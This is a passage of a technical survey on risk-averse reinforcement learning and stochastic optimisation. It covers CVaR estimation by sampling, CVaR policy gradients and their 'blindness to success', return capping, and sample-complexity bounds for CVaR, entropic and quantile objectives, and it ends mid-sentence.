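The obvious estimate follows a single simulated path and works backwards from its end, applying the formula for $H$ at every step. At each step, $Y$ is the reward plus the estimate already computed for the rest of the path. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.05$, each extra unit of loss below the threshold becomes $0.5+0.5/0.05=10.5$ units one step earlier. If this happens three times in a row, the loss grows by a factor of about 1,160. Some of these shortfalls appear only because an unlucky path makes a good state look terrible,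 and the earlier steps then multiply the error.

Simulating several continuations at each step would give more information about each state, but the work grows exponentially with the number of steps. Ten continuations at each of nine steps produce a billion paths.

Kozmík and Morton instead assume that a function that is quick to compute can rank the possible outcomes of a step. In their example, an investor divides money among four stock indices, and the ranking function is current wealth. They draw half the outcomes at each step from the worst $\alpha$ share of this ranking and use weights to correct for this. They also add a tail check, which counts a shortfall only if the outcome ranks in the worst share.

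The table gives the average estimate over 100 repetitions at $\alpha=0.05$, with standard deviations in brackets and signs reversed so that larger is better. A good pessimistic estimate should lie just below the bound from the cuts.

| Stages | Bound from cuts | Plain paths | Redirected paths | Redirected paths with tail check | Several continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.68 | 3.46 (0.10) | 3.50 (0.10) | 3.67 (0.03) | 2.90 (0.52) |
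| 10 | 7.64 | −93,000 (14,000) | −90,000 (87,000) | 7.55 (0.26) | −15 million (1.3 million) |
| 15 | 11.52 | Not reported | Not reported | 11.01 (0.67) | Not reported |

Redirecting the samples alone brings almost no improvement at ten stages. The improvement comes from the tail check, because it stops false shortfalls from multiplying. For 1,000 paths and ten stages, the full method took 30.0 seconds and the plain method took 31.6 seconds.

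The tail check is valid only if the ranking correctly identifies the worst outcomes. It does so when there are no trading costs, because an investor with more wealth can always do at least as well. With a trading cost of 0.3%, a slightly poorer investor who already holds the right shares may be better off. To allow for this, Kozmík and Morton widen the check to include outcomes near the boundary. At 15 stages, the gap between the two bounds grows from 4.4% to 9.5%. A reliable ranking may be much harder to find for a reservoir system, where the value depends on how the water is distributed.

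Splitting the draws equally also becomes less suitable over long horizons. In the ten-stage problem, each of the nine random steps has 50 equally likely outcomes, and the worst group contains two of them. A path avoids the worst group at every step with probability $0.96^9=0.69$, but the sampler draws such a path with probability only $0.5^9=0.002$. About two of the 1,112 paths in each estimate therefore represent 69% of the true probability, each with a weight of about 350. With 15 stages, the expected number of such paths among 3,572 is 0.2. Kozmík and Morton chose one half for simplicity and note that a different share could work better. *On variance reduction of mean-CVaR Monte Carlo estimators* (Kozmík, 2015) derives a sampling scheme analytically for normally distributed variables.

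### Sampling with the adversary's probabilities

The adversarial form of CVaR suggests another sampling density. In the reservoir example, the objective gave the dry outcome a weight of 0.75 instead of its true probability of 0.5. If the simulation draws dry periods with probability 0.75, the unweighted average of the sampled values estimates the risk-averse value. This estimate needs no likelihood ratio because the altered probabilities define the objective.

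Liu and Shapiro (2019) use such a change of probabilities to turn some risk-averse problems into ordinary ones that maximise a mean, and show its advantages in planning the operation of the Brazilian power system. The change is simplest when the same outcomes are bad whatever the operator does, as dry periods usually are. If the worst outcomes depend on the decision, the adversary's probabilities do too. *A Multicut Approach to Compute Upper Bounds for Risk-Averse SDDP* handles this by taking the probabilities from the current solution of the CVaR problem at each step of the forward pass.

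*Risk-Averse Stochastic Optimal Control* (2021) uses only single paths and proves that the average of its backward estimates is a pessimistic bound on the policy's nested value. The bound's tightness depends on the thresholds, which are inputs to the method.

### Checking a solution on a second sample

Samples can also give misleading estimates of how far a candidate solution is from the best. A cautious test should overestimate this gap on average, as the sample estimate does when the objective is the mean. The estimated best value is then too high on average, because the optimiser fits chance features of the sample, while the estimate for a fixed candidate is unbiased.

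*Assessing solution quality in risk-averse stochastic programs* (2024) shows that this test fails for risk measures such as CVaR. The candidate's sample CVaR is also too high on average, as it was for small batches in the machine example, so the estimated gap can be too small. The paper restores a cautious test by using an independent sample. For CVaR, this means fitting the threshold on one sample and averaging the shortfalls on another. Any fixed threshold gives at most the true CVaR on average, so the candidate's estimate is no longer biased upwards.

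## Can a policy be improved directly from its worst sampled runs?

A policy-gradient method describes the policy by a formula with adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. It simulates complete runs and changes $\theta$ to make good runs more likely. It doesn't need a table of values listing every state, and the actions can be continuous. For CVaR, the basic version updates $\theta$ using only the worst $\alpha$ share of runs.

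### The gradient of CVaR

For the mean, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[X]=\mathbb{E}\big[(X-c)\,G\big],\qquad G=\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$. The score $G$ is the direction in which to move $\theta$ to make the run more likely. The transition probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out and the learner need not know them. The constant $c$ can be anything, because the average score is zero.

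Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the corresponding formula for CVaR. Let $f$ be the density of the return and $v$ its VaR, so that CVaR is $\frac1\alpha\int_{-\infty}^{v}x f(x)\,dx$. A change in $\theta$ alters the density and also moves $v$:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\Big[\int_{-\infty}^{v}x\,\nabla f(x)\,dx+v f(v)\,\nabla v\Big].$$

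The probability below $v$ must remain $\alpha$, so $f(v)\nabla v=-\int_{-\infty}^{v}\nabla f(x)\,dx$. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X-v)\,\mathbf 1\{X\le v\}\,G\big].$$

The constant is no longer free: it has to be the VaR. Suppose the return is normal with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation 1, and $\alpha=0.5$. Raising $\theta$ by 1 raises CVaR by 1, so the gradient is 1. Without the VaR term, the formula gives $1-0.8\,\theta$, which at $\theta=5$ is −3 and points the wrong way. (The paper's appendix has a plus sign here, apparently a slip.)

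### One update on eight runs

In the coin example, a coin pays 0 or 5, and the player then chooses between a safe payment of 3 and a fair gamble on 0 or 8. Suppose the player ignores the coin and gambles with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ starts at 0, so $p=0.5$. The score is then $1-p=0.5$ for a gamble and $-p=-0.5$ for the safe payment. At $\alpha=0.5$, the fourth-lowest of eight returns, which is 5 here, estimates the VaR.

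| Runs | Return | Return minus 5 | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gamble | 0 | −5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 safe | 3 | −2 | −0.5 | 2 (both runs) |
| 1 gamble | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 safe, 1 gamble | 8 | Discarded | | |
| 1 gamble | 13 | Discarded | | |

The contributions add up to −0.5, and dividing by $\alpha N=4$ gives −0.125. With a step size of 1, the probability of gambling falls to about 0.47. The true CVaR is $3-p/2$, and the estimate equals its slope with respect to the policy parameter because the outcomes in the eight runs occur at their true frequencies.

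### Bias and discarded runs

Most batches do not match the true frequencies, and the estimated VaR is biased. Tamar and colleagues prove that the resulting bias in the gradient is at most of order $1/\sqrt N$. In small batches, this bias can make the estimated gradient zero. With 20 runs and $\alpha=0.05$, the tail contains one run, whose return is also the estimated VaR, so its contribution is always zero.

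The convergence theorem therefore lets the batches grow. With step sizes of $1/i$, for example, $(\log i)^4$ runs at update $i$ are enough, or about 2,300 at the thousandth update. Under smoothness conditions, the parameters then converge with probability 1 to a local optimum. In a test on Tetris with 1,000 games per update and $\alpha=0.05$, the learned policy had a better CVaR but a somewhat lower average score, mainly because it avoided deep gaps that score well only if the right piece arrives.

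Each of those updates used about 50 games and discarded 950. As with any tail estimate, the variance grows as $\alpha$ falls, but importance sampling can reduce it. At $\alpha=0.01$ with 200 games per update, importance sampling made Tamar and colleagues' method converge more than twice as fast.

### Constraints and critics

Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, maximise the mean return while requiring a CVaR of at least some level $c$. In terms of rewards, they look for a saddle point of

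$$\mathbb{E}[X]+\lambda\Big(b-\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(b-X)^+\big]-c\Big),$$

maximising over the policy and the threshold $b$ and minimising over the multiplier $\lambda\ge0$, which sets the price of missing the requirement. The threshold changes fastest and the multiplier slowest. In the batch above, with $b=5$ and $c=3$, the estimated CVaR is 2.75, so $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the shortage of 0.25.

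Scores summed over long runs are noisy, so Chow and Ghavamzadeh's actor-critic methods update the policy (the actor) after every step, using a critic, which is a fitted value function of the state and the remaining budget. One version updates the threshold and multiplier only when a run ends. The other updates them at every step too, and estimates the threshold's effect by comparing the critic's values at slightly higher and lower starting budgets. Chow and Ghavamzadeh prove convergence to a local saddle point.

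*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that direct updates of this kind can be fragile in practice. For its legged robots, the paper combines the CVaR constraint with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how much one update can change the action probabilities.

### Other coherent measures

*Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* uses the adversary's probabilities to extend the gradient to every coherent risk measure. The learner samples runs, solves a convex program for the adversary's worst weights on them, and averages the scores with those weights. For CVaR, the weights are $1/\alpha$ below the VaR and zero above it. This gives the earlier formula and extends it to discrete returns. The gradient has extra terms when the constraints on the adversary depend on the policy, as they do for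 the mean minus a multiple of the downside deviation.

For nested risk, the adversary changes the transition probabilities at every step, so the gradient needs a critic for the risk-adjusted values. The paper's method also needs fresh samples of the next state from any state and action, which *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* (2021) calls a strong assumption. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2021) uses neural networks for both actor and critic and covers convex measures, under which risk need not scale in proportion to the return. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) gives a method for two nested measures that doesn't alter the transition probabilities and can learn from data that earlier policies collected.

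Nested methods also waste samples. For hedging financial contracts, *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) multiplies the actor's batch size by $1/\alpha$, a factor of 20 for the worst 5%, so that enough bad transitions contribute.

### Why training can stall

Suppose the player in the coin example now sees the result, and gambles with probability $g$ after a 0 and $h$ after a 5. The best policy has $g=1$ and $h=0$, with a CVaR of 4. If training starts at $g=0.4$ and $h=0.6$, the VaR is 5. Every run in which the coin pays 5 returns at least 5, so it contributes nothing to the gradient, and the learner gets no information about $h$. As long as $h\ge g$, CVaR is $3-g/2$, so the gradient pushes $g$ down to 0 and training ends at a CVaR of 3. More runs would not help, because this is the exact gradient. If $g$ starts above $h$, CVaR is $3+g-1.5h$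 and the gradient leads to the best policy.

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem "blindness to success". In their Guarded Maze, an agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. A short path passes a post that is guarded 20% of the time, and when the guard is there the agent loses another 32 points on average. The short path therefore has the highest mean return, but a longer path has the best CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$.

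Early in training, up to 90% of runs reached neither the guard nor the target, and all of these returned −32. The worst 5% therefore all had the same return, so every difference $X-v$ was zero and the policy stopped changing. At one stage, up to half the runs in a batch reached the target by the long path, but none of them was among the worst 5%.

Greenberg and colleagues bound the chance of escape. If a share $\beta>\alpha$ of runs has the same lowest return, the probability that any of the next $n$ batches of $N$ runs yields a useful gradient is at most

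$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

With $\beta=0.25$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $N=400$, about 100 runs per batch have the lowest return, and the gradient is zero unless fewer than 20 do. Even over a million batches, the bound on the probability of ever getting a nonzero gradient is below $10^{-7}$. Larger batches make a nonzero gradient even less likely.

### Bad conditions, good actions

A run can go badly because of the agent's actions or the conditions it meets. Greenberg and colleagues propose sampling bad conditions more often while letting the learner see successful actions.

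The first is a risk-level schedule. At update $m$ of $M$, the learner uses the worst share

$$\alpha'=\max\Big(\alpha,\ 1-(1-\alpha)\frac{m}{\rho M}\Big),\qquad \rho=0.8.$$

In the maze, over 250 updates, it starts with nearly all runs, uses about half of them at update 100, and reaches the worst 5% at update 200.

The other part is a cross-entropy sampler, which learns which conditions are dangerous. In the maze it controls the guard's frequency and average charge. For each batch of 400 runs, it does the following:

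1. Draw 80 runs from the true conditions and 320 from the current sampling distribution.
2. Weight each run by its true probability divided by its sampling probability, limited to between 1/5 and 5.
3. Select roughly the worst 20% of runs, and set the guard's frequency and charge to their weighted averages in those runs.

The agent learned the long path only when training used both the sampler and the schedule. With the sampler alone, training stalled as before. With the schedule alone, the agent learned the short path, which looks best while the objective is close to the mean.

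In a driving simulation at $\alpha=0.01$, a car follows a leader that brakes hard in about 4% of runs. The combined method's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the baselines', while the standard CVaR gradient produced a policy with worse CVaR than one trained for the mean. The method requires a simulator or data collection process whose conditions the trainer can control, and someone must choose which conditions to vary. Limiting the weights also introduces some bias.

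### Return capping

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, need no control over the conditions. They keep every run but truncate high returns at a cap $C$, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(X,C)\big]=C-\mathbb{E}\big[(C-X)^+\big].$$

Luo and Delage (2026) point out in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that this is the shortfall problem from the budget method with a fixed target. With a cap of 8 in the coin example, the gradient points towards the best policy from any starting values of $g$ and $h$ strictly between 0 and 1.

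Mead and colleagues prove that capping preserves the optimum if $C$ is the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR. The budget formula gives a short proof. For every policy, $C-\frac1\alpha\mathbb{E}[(C-X)^+]$ is at most the policy's CVaR, and therefore at most the best CVaR. The policy with the best CVaR reaches this bound because $C$ is its VaR, so it has the smallest shortfall $\mathbb{E}[(C-X)^+]$. Any other policy with the same shortfall also reaches the bound, so it must have the best CVaR too.

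A wrong cap can change the solution, just as a wrong starting budget can. The right cap is usually unknown, so Mead and colleagues move it a fraction of the way towards the current policy's estimated VaR after each update. They also set a minimum cap, because if the cap falls to the lowest return, all runs have the same capped return and the gradient vanishes again. The CVaR of any known policy is a safe minimum, since it cannot exceed the best policy's VaR. They often use a value slightly above the CVaR of doing nothing, which is probably safe.

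However, a safe minimum does not ensure that the cap reaches the right value. Suppose the cap starts at 3, the CVaR of always playing safe. The player then plays safe after a 0, the VaR is 3, and the cap stays there, even if the learner solves each capped problem exactly. If the cap started at 13 and moved a fifth of the way to the VaR each time, it would settle at the correct value of 8.

At each step, the learner receives the increase in the capped total, the same telescoping credit as in reward redistribution. In a continuous version of the Guarded Maze, all six training runs with capping found the best CVaR policy. A version of PPO that learns only from the worst 5% found it in two of six runs, and the plain CVaR gradient found it in none. On a road-navigation task, capping and this PPO version performed similarly, except that two of the eight PPO runs failed to reach the goal.

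The correct cap was not always the best one for training. In both mazes, setting the minimum cap to the best policy's VaR led the agent to the short path, while a much lower minimum let it explore enough to find the long one. But the low minimum was unreliable in a spacecraft-landing task, so Mead and colleagues instead used the CVaR of the mean-maximising policy. Learning that policy took another 400,000 simulation steps.

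### Adding quantile gradients

Luo and Delage use the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles below $\alpha$. They combine the usual CVaR gradient with an estimated gradient for those quantiles, which they learn by a recursion related to Q-learning for VaR. At the start of each run, the learner draws a level between 0 and $\alpha$, then updates it from the rewards received. With this method, every run contributes to learning, including the successful ones.

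Luo and Delage tested the combined method with 20 runs per update and ten random seeds. In a maze at $\alpha=0.1$, it reliably found the safe route. Capping earned high returns but did not always find that route, and the plain gradient failed. Capping may have been at a disadvantage because they set the cap at the best policy's VaR, a setting that worked poorly in Mead and colleagues' mazes. The combined method also had the highest CVaR in a landing task. Nobody has proved that its quantile updates converge from an arbitrary start, but the learner can phase them out and finish with the ordinary CVaR gradient.

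For problems where the only decision is when to stop, *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) combines a gradually falling risk level with a soft penalty at each time step. It estimates the quantile from each batch, without a separate critic. Its finite-time guarantee covers the updates at a fixed risk level.

### Local optima and missing memory

These guarantees concern local optima, whereas the exact budget recursion finds the global optimum. Restricting the policy to depend only on the state sacrifices more performance. In the coin example, such a policy's CVaR cannot exceed 3, however well it is trained. Muni and colleagues note that most policy-gradient methods for CVaR search only among such policies.

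Mead and colleagues give the policy the running total as an input, and Chow and Ghavamzadeh's actor-critic methods use the budget. Luo and Delage leave the running total out because policies that track a changing level are hard to learn with neural networks. In their tests, an earlier method that uses the running total to predict whether a run will end in the tail failed on two of three tasks. The mazes are a weak test of how much leaving the total out hurts performance, because an agent can follow the long path without remembering its past rewards.

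## How many samples do risk-sensitive objectives require?

Researchers count samples in two ways. A regret bound limits a learner's total loss, or regret, over $K$ episodes. The loss in each episode is the difference between the best achievable risk value and the risk value of the policy the learner played. A sample-complexity bound with a generative model assumes the learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. It gives the number of simulator calls that are enough to find, with high probability, a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best.

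If the regret over $K$ episodes is at most $C\sqrt K$, the average loss per episode is at most $C/\sqrt K$. A policy picked at random from those played is therefore within $\epsilon$ of the best on average after $C^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. A sample bound that assumes a simulator cannot in general be converted into a regret bound, because a simulator can start from states that a player would almost never reach.

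Lower bounds apply to the hardest problems of a given size, and many problems need fewer samples. Below, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and the bounds omit constant and logarithmic factors unless stated.

### Static CVaR over repeated episodes

For static CVaR with total returns between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of

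$$\sqrt{\frac{SAK}{\alpha}}.$$

A single decision shows why the number of samples depends on $\alpha$. Suppose an action pays 0 with probability $p\le\alpha$ and 1 otherwise, so its CVaR is $1-p/\alpha$. To tell a CVaR of 0.5 from one of 0.4, the learner must distinguish $p=0.25$ from $p=0.30$ when $\alpha=0.5$, but $p=0.005$ from $p=0.006$ when $\alpha=0.01$. The number of trials needed is roughly $p(1-p)$ divided by the squared difference in $p$, which is 75 in the first case and about 5,000 in the second. In general, detecting a CVaR gap of $\epsilon$ takes about $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ trials per action. With $A$ actions and $K$ episodes, gaps smaller than about $\sqrt{A/(\alpha K)}$ go undetected, and a loss of that size in every episode adds up to $\sqrt{AK/\alpha}$.

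Before each episode, Wang and colleagues' algorithm does the following:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the counts in earlier episodes.
2. Run the budget recursion for the expected shortfall with these estimates, and subtract a bonus that is larger for actions with little data, so that the learner tries them.
3. Choose the starting budget $b$ that maximises $b-\hat V(b)/\alpha$, where $\hat V(b)$ is the resulting optimistic estimate of the expected shortfall.
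4. Play the resulting policy.

They proved that its regret is at most of order $\sqrt{SAK}/\alpha$ in general. This exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $1/\sqrt\alpha$, which is 10 at $\alpha=0.01$. They could remove this factor only by assuming that every relevant return has a density above some positive level, which rules out returns that take only a few values. Chen proved the bound without this factor for the same algorithm, and did not need the assumption.

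### Why the shortfall stays small

Chen's argument starts from the choice of budget. When rewards are non-negative, a budget of 0 can never leave a shortfall, so its score in step 3 is 0. The chosen budget $\hat b$ must score at least as well:

$$\hat b-\frac{\hat V(\hat b)}{\alpha}\ge 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat V(\hat b)\le\alpha\hat b\le\alpha.$$

The policy's true expected shortfall is therefore at most $\alpha$ plus the estimation error. In the coin example, the best budget was 8 and the expected shortfall was 2, which is below $0.5\times8=4$.

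The shortfall $Y$ also lies between 0 and 1, so $Y^2\le Y$ and

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)\le\mathbb{E}[Y^2]\le\mathbb{E}[Y]\le\alpha+\text{estimation error}.$$

This matters because the regret is at most of order

$$\frac1\alpha\sqrt{SA\times\text{total variance over the }K\text{ episodes}}$$

plus smaller terms. Wang and colleagues' general proof bounded each episode's variance by 1, which gives $\sqrt{SAK}/\alpha$. Replacing 1 with $\alpha$ gives $\sqrt{SAK/\alpha}$.

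The earlier proof needed a density because it compared the chosen budget with the true quantile. Chen shows that this comparison can be meaningless. If a single step gives a reward of 0 with probability exactly $\alpha$ and 1 otherwise, every budget from 0 to 1 scores 0, so the quantile is not unique. But even with a budget of 1, the variance of the shortfall is only $\alpha(1-\alpha)$.

### The worst half against the worst 1%

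The table estimates how many episodes bring the average loss down to 0.1 in a problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps. Each estimate comes from setting one term of the bounds to 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Term | α = 0.5 | α = 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, and leading term of the new upper bound | 8,000 | 400,000 | 50 |
| Largest remaining term of the new upper bound | 160,000 | 29 million | 184 |
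| Leading term of the earlier general bound | 16,000 | 40 million | 2,500 |

The remaining terms in Chen's bound are

$$\frac{SATK^{1/4}+S^2AT}{\alpha}.$$

The other terms grow more slowly with $K$ than the leading term, but they still contain the full factor $1/\alpha$. The leading term dominates only after about 64 million episodes at $\alpha=0.5$ and 160 billion at $\alpha=0.01$. Chen therefore claims optimality only for the leading term. If $\alpha$ shrinks as $K$ grows, the other terms may always dominate.

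The constants are also large. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so regret over $K$ episodes cannot exceed $K$. With Chen's explicit constants and 95% confidence, the bound does not fall below $K$ until about $4\times10^{11}$ episodes at $\alpha=0.5$ and $7\times10^{13}$ at $\alpha=0.01$. The theorem is useful for understanding how regret scales, but not for estimating how long to train in practice.

### Why the budget needs no extra samples

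The budget does not appear in these bounds, even though it can take infinitely many values. If a learner treated every pair of state and budget as a separate unknown state, a grid of 40,000 budget levels would multiply the number of states, and therefore the required episodes, by 40,000.

The learner knows how each reward changes the budget. It still has to learn the probability of each next state, which depends only on the original state and action, so one observed transition improves the estimate for every budget. In Wang and colleagues' setting, the learner also knows the reward distributions in advance.

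The estimates must be accurate at all budgets simultaneously. The probability of a large error at any one budget falls exponentially with the number of samples, so covering $N$ budgets adds only a term of order $\log N$ to the number of samples needed. For 40,000 budgets, $\log N$ is about 10.6. Chávez and Li extend this argument to a continuous running total by placing a grid over the possible totals and showing that the value functions they need change at a bounded rate between grid points.

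Computing time still grows with the number of budget levels, so a grid that barely affects the number of samples required can make the computation take thousands of times longer.

### Static measures with a simulator

Chávez and Li bound the number of simulator calls for the static measures that their running-total method can optimise. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and the function applied to the total cost has a slope of at most $L$, the numbers of calls are of order

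$$\frac{SAT^3L^2}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{to evaluate a policy},\qquad \frac{SAT^4L^2}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{to find a good one}.$$

For CVaR, $L=1/\alpha$, so finding a good policy takes order $SAT^4/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ calls. For the mean, $L=1$, and the bound matches the best possible rate when transition probabilities can change between steps.

One factor of $T$ arises because each step has its own transition probabilities to estimate. A further factor of $T^2$ comes from the variance of the total transformed cost, which is the sum of the variances from each step and is at most $(TL)^2$.

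The last factor of $T$ appears only when the learner chooses the policy. For a policy fixed in advance, the estimation errors at different steps partly cancel, like independent noise. A policy chosen from the same samples may favour actions whose errors all have the same sign. Chávez and Li's proof therefore adds the typical errors instead of their squares, which can increase the total error by a factor of $\sqrt T$ and the number of samples by a factor of $T$.

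They also treat continuous states and actions, where a table of transition counts is impossible. They assume that the next state is a known, smooth function of the state, the action and random noise whose distribution does not depend on the decision-maker's actions. A reservoir with random inflows fits this description if releases do not affect rainfall. One sampled inflow then gives information about every water level. The bound grows in proportion to the number of state variables instead of the number of states, and finding a good policy takes order $T^5L^2/\epsilon^2$ samples for a fixed number of variables. The extra factor of $T$ arises because small differences between states can grow exponentially over the horizon, which makes the grid used in the proof exponentially larger, and the bound depends on the logarithm of the grid's size.

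### Nested CVaR

The results with a simulator concern discounted problems with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Let $H=1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon, so $\gamma=0.95$ gives $H=20$. The tightest upper bound comes from a 2025 paper by Zilong Deng, Simon Khan and Shaofeng Zou. They show that order

$$\frac{SAH^4}{\alpha^2\epsilon^2}$$

calls are enough to find a good policy, and that at least order $(1-\gamma\alpha)SAH^4/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ are necessary. For small $\alpha$, the two differ by a factor of $1/\alpha$.

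Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, analyse a simple method that estimates the transition probabilities and then runs the nested recursion. Their theorem covers a whole family of risk measures, and for CVaR it gives $SAH^6/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$. This is weaker than the specialised bound by a factor of $H^2$. They also state a new lower bound,

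$$\frac{SAH^2}{\alpha^2\epsilon^2},$$

and conclude that $1/\alpha^2$ is the correct dependence. At $\gamma=0.95$, this improves on the older lower bound only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.0025.

A simple example gives reason to doubt this conclusion. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 with probability $f$, and otherwise to a state worth $H$. If $f<\alpha$, the CVaR is $H(1-f/\alpha)$, so an error of $\epsilon$ in the CVaR corresponds to an error of $\alpha\epsilon/H$ in $f$. Detecting an error that small takes about $fH^2/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ calls, which is at most $H^2/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$. If $f\geq\alpha$, the CVaR is 0 regardless of the exact value of $f$.

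The same reasoning applies to the whole recursion. With $N$ calls per state and action, the typical error in a one-step CVaR is at most about $H/\sqrt{\alpha N}$, and the recursion multiplies it by at most $H$. When $\epsilon$ is small, order $SAH^4/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ calls should therefore be enough to estimate the optimal values. Mortensen and Talebi also state a lower bound for that task, again proportional to $1/\alpha^2$. It conflicts with this estimate when $\alpha$ is far below $1/H^2$, so the dependence on $\alpha$ should be treated as unsettled.

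These bounds are polynomial in the horizon, whereas Ruszczyński and Zhang's regret bound for nested risk grows exponentially with it. An important reason is that the polynomial bounds assume access to a simulator. In the example of ten independent losses, nested CVaR gave full weight to an event with a probability of one in ten billion. A learner that can only play episodes would need about ten billion of them to see what happens after that event, but a learner with a simulator can start from the state that follows it.

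The number of samples required becomes infinite for the worst case, which is the limit of CVaR as $\alpha$ falls to zero. Suppose an action has succeeded in all 10,000 calls. The worst case is success if the action never fails, but it is failure if the action fails once in a million calls on average, and such an action would still have a 99% chance of succeeding 10,000 times in a row. Since the failure probability could be smaller still, no fixed number of calls can determine the worst case. Mortensen and Talebi show that, within the family of objectives they study, learning is possible exactly when the utility function is finite everywhere, apart from cases that reduce to the mean.

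Chávez and Li find a similar limit for static risk measures that let an adversary change the distribution subject to a penalty. If the penalty grows only in proportion to how much the adversary inflates a probability, the adversary can still give substantial weight to events that almost never happen, and the problem becomes statistically intractable.

### Entropic risk

The entropic measure also depends on very rare events when the product of risk aversion $\lambda$ and the horizon is large. Suppose a return is $H$ with probability $1-q$ and 0 otherwise. Its entropic value is

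$$-\frac1\lambda\log\big[(1-q)e^{-\lambda H}+q\big].$$

If $q=e^{-\lambda H}$, the two terms in the bracket are almost equal, and the possibility of failure lowers the value by about $0.69/\lambda$. With $H=20$ and $\lambda=0.5$, a failure probability of 0.000045 lowers the value from 20 to 18.6. A learner needs about 22,000 samples to see one such failure on average.

Estimating the value to within $\epsilon$ takes more. The error in $q$ must be at most about $2\lambda\epsilon q$, which requires around

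$$\frac{q}{(2\lambda\epsilon q)^2}=\frac{e^{\lambda H}}{4\lambda^2\epsilon^2}$$

samples. For $\epsilon=0.1$, this is 2.2 million at $\lambda=0.5$ and 12 billion at $\lambda=1$.

*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* proves that, for discounted problems with nested entropic risk and a simulator, the number of samples must grow exponentially in $\lambda H$. Its lower bound is $SAe^{\lambda H}/(\lambda^2\epsilon^2)$, but its upper bound contains $e^{2\lambda H}$. At $\lambda H=10$, the exponential factors are about 22,000 and 485 million.

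*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) reduced the exponent in the upper bound to $\lambda H$ by analysing the same algorithm more carefully. The upper bound still exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $H^2$ for estimating the optimal values. For finding a good policy, the factor is $H^2$ times the smaller of $S$ and $H^2$. With $H=20$ and $S=100$ states, these factors are 400 and 40,000.

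Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, closed the exponential gap for finite horizons, where the learner plays episodes until it can name a good policy. They trace the extra exponent to loose control of the sampling error in the exponential utility. In a one-step example, $e^{-\lambda X}$ lies between 0 and 1, and its mean can be as small as $e^{-\lambda H}$. Using only the range gives an error of about $1/\sqrt N$, so the relative error can reach $e^{\lambda H}/\sqrt N$. But the variance is at most the mean, as for the shortfall in Chen's proof. Using this variance bound gives a relative error of at most $e^{\lambda H/2}/\sqrt N$, which halves the exponent in the number of samples.

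For small $\epsilon$, Essakine and Vernade's upper and lower bounds both have the order

$$\frac{SAT\,e^{\lambda G}}{\lambda^2\epsilon^2},$$

where $G$ is the largest total reward possible in one episode. Using $G$ instead of $T$ can make a large difference. If only the last of 100 steps pays a reward, and that reward is at most 1, then $G=1$. The factor $SAT$ comes from a problem in which only one action, in one state and at one time, is slightly better than the rest, so the learner has to test them all.

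Essakine and Vernade also show that converting a regret bound into a sample bound, by picking a random policy from the episodes, squares the bound's exponential factor. The best regret bounds for entropic risk grow with $e^{\lambda T}$, so the resulting sample bound grows with $e^{2\lambda T}$.

### Quantiles

A quantile can jump when probabilities change slightly, so regret for a quantile objective also depends on how close a policy comes to such a jump. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues measure this closeness with a probability gap $\rho$. It is the minimum, over all deterministic policies, of $\alpha$ minus the probability that the policy's return is strictly below its VaR.

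In the coin example, the gap is 0.25 at $\alpha=0.5$ but only 0.01 at $\alpha=0.51$. At $\alpha=0.51$, always playing safe has a VaR of 8, because the return is 3 with probability only 0.5. If the coin paid 0 with probability 0.52 instead, the VaR would be 3. The learner must therefore estimate this probability to within about 0.01, which takes around 2,500 tosses.

Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues prove that for some problems every algorithm has a regret of at least order

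$$\frac{T}{\rho}\sqrt{AK}$$

once $K$ is large enough, when each step pays between 0 and 1. CVaR has no such dependence on a gap, because moving a small probability $\delta$ from one outcome to another changes it by at most $\delta/\alpha$ times the range of returns.

Their own algorithm plans with the smoothed quantile, which averages the quantiles in a narrow band below $\alpha$. Once the band is no wider than $\rho$, the smoothed quantile equals the exact one. Since $\rho$ is unknown, the band shrinks slowly as episodes accumulate, with width $\alpha/\log(e+t)$ at episode $t$. The regret is at most of order

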